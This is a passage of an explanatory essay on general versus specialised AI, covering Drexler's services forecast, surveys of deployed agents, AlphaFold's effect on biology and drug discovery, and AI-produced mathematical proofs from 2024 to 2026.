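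The result depends heavily on how the trillion dollars is divided between the general model and each adaptation. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation cost the same, automating 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, saving only about half the price of separate systems. The case for general models therefore depends on adaptation being cheap.

Even so, the post predicted that some specialisation would survive, because large general models are expensive to run. A small, cheap model could handle translation, but an AI chief executive might need even more breadth than a person has, so its owners would have little reason to cut the model down.

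Drexler reviewed his own report in the same year. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that one general technology could provide many services. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that people still used AI in bounded roles, and that general ability made those roles easier to fill.

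Commenters on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about whether Drexler had been right to expect millions of AIs rather than one unified system. One argued that there were only a handful, because every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values. The reply was that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had predicted, and that a general model could still fill many separate roles, just as versatile human assistants do. They disagreed over whether to count models or jobs. The number of models matters more for whether AI is becoming general, because a model that can do a hundred jobs is a broad system even if each job is narrow.

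### The forecast in 2026

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how organisations use AI agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or on trial. They recruited participants largely through events and professional networks, so the survey percentages are rough.

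Drexler's expectation about training has proved the least accurate. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, and most of those that named their model used a leading general-purpose one from Anthropic or OpenAI. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of teams gave written instructions to an off-the-shelf model and did no further training. The agents worked in 26 fields, including finance, health care and retail. One helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, and another helped software engineers sort through incidents. In 2019 Drexler would have expected such different jobs to use substantially different systems. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that developing a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much.

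This also suggests that the training needed to adapt a model is cheap. Much of the remaining cost is in making the system dependable. About three quarters of the deployed agents relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks, often because no suitable one existed. The invented figure of $1 billion per task leaves out this work unless "adaptation" includes it.

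Drexler's forecast was much more accurate about how people would use AI. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and over 90% served people rather than other software. For larger projects, developers use "agent harnesses" such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which break the project into tasks that a model can handle. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent.

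Drexler expected bounded jobs because work divides naturally into parts, but Pan and colleagues found that teams limited their agents mainly because reliability was their biggest problem. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that models were not yet reliable enough for long periods of independent work. If unreliability is the reason, the limits should loosen as models improve. The ten-step figure is a year old, and OpenAI's more recent computer tests had GPT-6 Astra working for roughly 40 minutes on each task. A longer task won't necessarily be done by a single agent, however, since developers also set large groups of agents to work on one problem.

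Specialist models have survived in some places. In the survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats the spread of such compound systems as a sign that his framework anticipated the direction of AI. The interviews give a more mixed picture:

- Three teams paired a chemistry model with a general reasoning model, and two combined a language model with one that produces speech. This is the division of labour that Drexler predicted.
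- Another team sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money, which says little about specialised knowledge.
- One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade would have broken its software. This has nothing to do with specialisation.

Another team trained an open model for infrastructure maintenance because the volume of work made a leading proprietary model too expensive. This fits the prediction in the forum post that running costs would keep some specialised models in use.

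*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI by itself. But if most of those agents are copies of one model with different tools and instructions, much of the generality is already in the model. A patchwork of separately trained chemistry, speech and planning systems would be much better evidence for Drexler's original idea.

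### Large gains without a single mind

Drexler was wrong to expect that most tasks would need separately trained systems, but this mistake affects his forecast of how broad each system would be much more than his forecast of how much people would gain from AI. On his account, AI is valuable because of the tasks it completes, so a customer who needs a bridge designed gains as much from ten cooperating specialists as from one system that does everything. He was right that people can get useful work from AI by dividing the work into bounded tasks.

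Large human projects already work this way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that nobody who worked on the Moon landings understood every part of the spacecraft, and that no single agent controlled the whole project. In *The Platform*, Drexler divides the making of any complex system into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually speed up every stage. AI research is itself work of this kind, so better AI services could help to produce still better ones, and no single system would need to understand all five stages.

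There is some evidence of gains from bounded agents, but it comes from the people who build them. Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that agents which took minutes to respond were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. These were mostly routine background jobs, such as preparing requests for insurance approval. Drexler's forecast also requires gains of that size in designing spacecraft and developing medicines, where paperwork is only a small part of the task.

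## AlphaFold: how much a single-purpose system can change

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is probably the best-known specialised system in science. Economists who were not involved in building it have measured what happened after its release.

### The problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is slow. The most common method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the pattern they make. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that each structure takes months or years of work and often costs $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers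 have found the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose amino acid order they know.

A protein's sequence determines its shape, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape from the sequence. But there are too many possible shapes to check them all. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal observed that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Checking 10^13 every second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

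Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors later compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions, and assessors treat 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' averages rarely passed 40 until 2018, when the first AlphaFold scored nearly 60. AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, scored nearly 90 in 2020.

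### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The program first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. This alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in the folded protein, for example, a mutation that makes the 12th bulkier may spoil the fold unless the 80th becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. Positions that change together are therefore likely to be close in space.

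These clues make predictions much more accurate. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested OpenDDE, a recent folding program, on 334 proteins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions averaged 0.94 with an alignment and 0.44 without one.

AlphaFold 2 passes the alignment to a neural network with 48 blocks, which maintains two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids and gradually comes to represent how the two are positioned relative to each other. The network refines both tables using attention, a technique that language models also use. Attention calculates how much weight each entry should give to others. The tables exchange information in every block.

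The pair table also has some geometry built in. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the triangles it forms with other amino acids.

Another part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats the amino acids as separate pieces, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to stay joined while they move, so the program can adjust the whole protein at once. AlphaFold then sends the result back through the network several times to refine it further.

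AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains, these scores correlated with true accuracy at 0.76, which is high enough for a biologist to use them to judge which parts of a prediction to rely on and which to be wary of.

DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on both sets. At the CASP structure-prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

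### What biologists did with the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published a free database of 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost every human protein. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, as Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures.

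Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept solving protein structures at almost exactly the same rate after AlphaFold, at least until early 2024, and kept starting new projects. AlphaFold made some of that work easier. Crystallographers usually interpret their X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. When no remotely similar structure existed, just under half managed to use this shortcut before AlphaFold. That share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards.

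Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a seemingly different result: researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures. But this is an association among people who chose to adopt it, and other research that Hill and Stein cite found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to do so. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reduced this problem by matching researchers on their earlier records, but since the field's total output hardly changed, much of the difference probably reflects who adopted AlphaFold.

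The effect on the rest of biology is clearer. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. The number of papers about proteins without one rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, was studying how an egg protein in zebrafish recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, which nobody had connected with reproduction, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins form a complex that the egg protein recognises, and further experiments supported the idea.

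These percentages are relative, so part of the rise may be attention moving from well-studied proteins to neglected ones. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 published only 2.5% more papers. By this crude measure, scientists' total output rose by a few percent at most, while the cost of a usable structure fell from around $100,000 to almost nothing. AlphaFold is still strong evidence that a program with no breadth can bring an enormous gain at one step of research, though the gain for research as a whole was much smaller.

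### How far it has changed medicine

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a map of the protein should help chemists design them. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether candidate molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no rise in these tests for newly mapped proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release, although the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests private. They suggest this is because a structure can show where a molecule might fit, but not whether blocking that protein would help a patient. Finding that out takes experiments in cells and animals.

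Later programs deal more directly with drugs. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company set up in 2021 to design medicines. Its current system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). In February 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how small molecules fit proteins.

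In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding from investors and positive results from preclinical research. But six years after AlphaFold 2's success at CASP, the company's first drugs had not yet reached clinical trials.

AlphaFold 2 solved a narrower problem than "understanding proteins". It typically predicts a protein's default shape, but proteins move, and a biologist may need the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached or the surroundings turn acidic. Even the predictions of default shapes can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were significantly out of position.

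Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to know its function. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) discusses pseudoenzymes, which have kept the fold of an enzyme but lost its chemical activity. By one estimate, they make up 5% to 10% of the proteins in enzyme families. A biologist could have a perfect prediction of a pseudoenzyme's structure and still be wrong about what it does. AlphaFold's predictions are even further from showing whether a drug is safe and effective in people.

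### Why specialisation worked

AlphaFold had unusually good data. The Protein Data Bank dates from the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures represent about $13 billion of laboratory work, and they are free to use. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also stresses that AlphaFold built on decades of experiments.

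The task was also easy to score, since a program can compare predicted positions with measured ones, and CASP's blind tests made it hard for anyone to fool themselves. The input was always a sequence and the output was always coordinates, so AlphaFold never had to interpret users' requests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress on "a bottleneck problem with a clear definition and existing data".

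Weather forecasting has all of these features. Meteorologists have decades of measurements, the input is today's weather and the output is tomorrow's, and anyone can check the forecast a day later. Predicting a crystal's properties from its composition and arrangement of atoms is similar, though making the crystal may be a separate problem. Specialised models exist for both kinds of prediction.

Predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein is a less favourable case. The task is well defined, and the public database ChEMBL holds over 24 million measurements, but only 1% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had any measurements between 2017 and 2024. Drug companies hold many more results privately, which may be why MSD is contributing its data to a partnership with Isomorphic Labs, described by Robinson in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026). Predicting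 whether a drug will help patients is a much less favourable case, because each new data point requires a clinical trial and the result depends on the dose, the patients and the disease as well as the molecule.

### Can general models do the same job?

So far, general-purpose models cannot predict protein structures well by themselves. Liu and colleagues asked four of them to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without using tools. The table gives average scores on three sets of 60 proteins, where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold is a specialised model.

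| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | CAMEO-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The general models barely beat a chain that follows a random path. But writing thousands of coordinates as text is an awkward way to show knowledge of proteins, and Mungall and Joachimiak got better results with simpler questions. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 the sequences of 12 proteins with newly released structures and no close relative in the Protein Data Bank. The model correctly classified 76% of the amino acids as part of a coil, a strand or neither, while the best single answer, given for every amino acid, would have scored 57%. It also named pairs of amino acids that it predicted were far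 apart in the chain but touching in the folded protein, and 37% of these were correct, against 2% by chance. It correctly identified the function of only 5 of the 12 proteins.

Mungall and Joachimiak did not run specialised tools for comparison, but they cite a benchmark, PG-LLM, in which thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein by predicted performance in a laboratory test. The best model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor. General models have evidently learned a fair amount of protein biology, but not enough to replace a folding program.

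Liu and colleagues are trying to put both abilities into one model. Their system, Calpha, connects a small language model to parts of existing protein models, and it scored 0.82, 0.67 and 0.91 on the proteins in the table. Sending the information through the language model didn't make the predictions more accurate, and the protein training lowered the language model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. This drop is negative transfer, as LeCun and colleagues would predict. The training mix may explain much of it, since three quarters of the language training was protein tasks, and a run with even less general text lost another five points.

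### General models that run specialised ones

A general model can also call a folding program as a tool, which makes a very large difference in protein design. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested twelve language models without tools, and ten produced no valid designs when asked to design a small protein that attaches to a particular site on another protein.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models had to design proteins that bind to 15 targets. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available design and folding models, and selected the most promising candidates. People wrote a long initial prompt but gave no scientific guidance after that. Two outside firms made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22%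 and 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field.

The comparison with the field is loose because the typical success rate comes from other projects with different targets and budgets. No human experts ran the same tools on the same 15 targets with the same computing power, which was up to 12,500 hours on high-end chips per session. On one target, Claude's success rate was 40%, against 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition, but on another, all 90 designs failed. Anthropic acknowledges that a protein that binds well is only a first step towards a drug.

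Companies are starting to build products around this way of working. According to Anthropic, Claude Science, which it released in June 2026, runs the company's existing general models and connects them to specialised ones such as OpenFold3 and Boltz-2. The makers of Boltz designed their drug-discovery service for AI agents as well as people (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*).

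The arrangement closely resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that a general-purpose model coordinates them. In the Claude experiment, that model replaced the expert who would otherwise have spent weeks running the design programs, while the specialised programs still did the folding. If testers include the tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the system can fold proteins about as well as the best program it can use. Without tools, the general models that Liu and colleagues tested could hardly fold proteins at all.

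## Mathematics, 2024 to 2026: from purpose-built provers to general models

Specialised programs still do the central step in protein folding, but they no longer lead in mathematics. In 2024 the strongest results came from systems built only to prove theorems. By the end of 2026 general-purpose language models had overtaken them and settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, in one case for 167 years.

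### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It combined a small language model with a conventional program that used fixed rules to derive new facts about a figure. Such a program gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the figure yet. Suppose a triangle has AB equal to AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof is easy once D, the midpoint of BC, is added, because the triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths and so the same angles. The language model, trained on 100 million artificial geometry problems, supplied additions of this kind. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

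AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, could attempt other branches of mathematics because it worked in Lean. Leonardo de Moura released this proof-checking program in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof file and rejects the file if any step fails.

Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, for example, so a carelessly worded statement can be true for a reason nobody intended. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so it is much less work to check.

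Searching for a proof is harder than searching for a chess move, because a chess player has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a step in a proof can introduce any mathematical expression. OpenAI's 2022 prover dealt with this by having a language model propose the steps. AlphaProof did the same and added the kind of reinforcement learning that Google DeepMind had developed for board games. Its network proposed steps, a search explored the promising ones, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. Whenever the system completed a proof, training made the network more likely to propose the steps in it. For practice material, Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean.

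At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

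### The turn to general models

A year later OpenAI scored 35 points, enough for gold, with what OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes as a general-purpose reasoning model. The model read the problems in English and wrote its proofs in prose, so nobody had to translate either, and people rather than Lean graded the answers. Google DeepMind reached the same score that month with a version of Gemini, its general model. In early 2022 the community forecast on the site Metaculus had put an AI gold medal much later, in December 2032, according to *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a forum post about OpenAI's earlier prover.

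Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an hour or two. On open problems, general models at first did best when their output was checked automatically. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes and revises programs that construct mathematical objects, and an automatic scorer keeps the best programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried it on 67 problems by May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

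First Proof, in February 2026, was a test without such a scorer. Leading mathematicians set ten research problems that they had already solved, a couple of them after years of trying. OpenAI tried the problems with an unreleased model that it was training to reason rigorously for many hours. It estimated that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had also thought the proof for problem 2 was correct, until outside mathematicians found that it was wrong.

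The model had noticeable human help in February. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

In May another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitably scaled square grid. The model found arrangements that do. Human mathematicians quickly built on the idea. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers by other researchers, one of which disproves another famous conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*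 (2026) describes a different kind of system that was also making progress that month, an agent that combined language models with Lean and solved nine of Erdős's open problems.

OpenAI's ten advances followed in August, ranging from the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions to group theory. The system was an early version of Astra, much the same general model that lawyers now use to draft contracts. OpenAI says the model produced the mathematical arguments, while people prepared the manuscripts with its help and took responsibility for their correctness. The model then translated each argument into Lean. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at the public prices of a cheaper model. But OpenAI calls the ten "a selection" and doesn't say how many problems the model tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or the cost of the failures.

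### Ten thousand agents and a disputed discovery

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. Real fluids can't, so the equations would stop describing them at that point. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite.

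About 10,000 copies of a general model more capable than GPT-6 Astra worked on the problem as agents. They could run code, exchange messages and read a stored copy of the web, including published human work. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

People directed the work by choosing the problems and asking some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

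OpenAI's executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same price. Most of the rest went on problems the agents didn't solve.

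Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards the same result. For about a year they had used Anthropic's models to develop a method begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and on August 15 they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a force, as Scientific American reports. OpenAI launched its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

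OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Axios, the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use an AI laboratory's tools for unpublished discoveries. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger theorem, in which the fluid blows up without an outside force.

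### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The shares of the 372 in the table come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the other figures are derived from them.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
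| Any result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

The model fully solved roughly one problem in 17, which is a very high rate for research problems that specialists had left open. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases, and the rest were general proofs.

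Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts were in algebraic geometry, contained a sign error and had no Lean version (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even $17,000 is less than many mathematicians earn in three months.

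The average also hides some exceptions, such as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which did not come from the standard procedure and presumably took far more than three hours.

OpenAI disclosed more about failures than it had in August, since it gave the number of problems tried. But it published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, all successes. Outsiders therefore learned very little about the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve, such as whether it came close or whether it failed more often in some fields than in others.

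People wrote the problems and the prompts, and the model did most of the rest. This is a large change from February, eight months earlier, when staff chose between attempts and suggested strategies.

### November and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it through a rule that gives each whole number t a 1/ln(t) chance of being prime. Adding up these chances predicts the number of primes up to any limit. Up to a million, the rule predicts 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

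If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. There are about 2 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24, and the prediction for that range would be off by at most a few times 10^12. The weaker theorem that OpenAI released in October allows an error of around 10^21, which is still far better than anything mathematicians had proved before.

In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

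On November 20 Alpöge announced a full proof, which he had found with Claude. He was an expert collaborator in the work, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The result surprised people who follow the field closely. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

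The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No person can read that much, so mathematicians checked it by machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling every file, running them through Lean's kernel again, and checking the proof with a second kernel that other programmers wrote independently. Every check passed. The second kernel matters because Lean's own has had bugs, some of which let people "prove" that 0 equals 1.

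### What it means that VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The theorem concerns two quantities that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

For a larger square table, each product multiplies together one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all such products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a table with the numbers 1 to 9 in three rows, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

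A table with three rows has only six products, but one with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18, which is impractical to add up one by one. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can repeat this until every number below the diagonal is zero, then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. With 20 rows this takes a few thousand operations. The same row operation changes the permanent, so this shortcut doesn't work for it, and the best known method roughly doubles the work with each added row.

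In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no good shortcut exists for computing the permanent. More exactly, he conjectured that any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. A method that needed n^10 steps, or even n^1000, would prove him wrong. The conjecture is hard to prove because a proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

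Progress had been slow. One of OpenAI's ten results in August showed that methods which never reuse an intermediate result need at least about n^4/log n steps. That was an advance, but the bound is still below a fixed power of n, n^4, and most methods do reuse results. Anthropic's November proof shows that every method needs at least n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant. The exponent rises without limit as n grows, so the number of steps eventually passes any fixed power of n. The rise is very slow, and if c were 1, the exponent would reach 3 only when the table had about 500 billion rows. OpenAI's bound of the same form is a little weaker, with a power of 1/4 in place of 1/3.

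Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher on computational complexity, explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs use an elaborate kind of compression and then an old method called diagonalisation. This method shows that a list is missing something by constructing an object that differs from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on. Some mathematicians had spent years on Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed directly at a consequence of this theorem, but neither proof used it.

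The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) says that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge described the work as going far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The theorem does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual digits of a number, which might allow shortcuts that addition and multiplication alone do not.

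### Other results of November

OpenAI then answered a question about how fast computers can multiply matrices, the tables of numbers they multiply constantly. The obvious method takes about n^3 operations for two matrices with n rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81, and decades of further work cut it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 2.25 in October, and on November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. When n doubles, the number of operations grows at least 4.76-fold, compared with 5.17-fold for the best method of 2024 and 8-fold for the obvious one.

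The proof assumes that a better method exists and uses it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it is smaller than another theorem allows. Maier points out that this will not change practical computing, because the savings appear only for enormous tables.

Earlier in November, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The proof rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups that few experts had thought possible, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

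A model that anyone can pay to use also produced a major result. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It is the first non-random method to do this in time proportional to the size of the input. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

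### Understanding, problem choice and credit

Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet do this for anyone. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge tried to write a prose version but gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but leaves their proofs to the Lean files.

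De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that an argument that gives people no insight isn't a proof. This seems too strong. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another theorem can now rely on it, even if nobody understands why it is true. But they are right that the insight is missing. Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Mathematicians can't use any new idea in this proof elsewhere until someone finds it among the 17 million lines.

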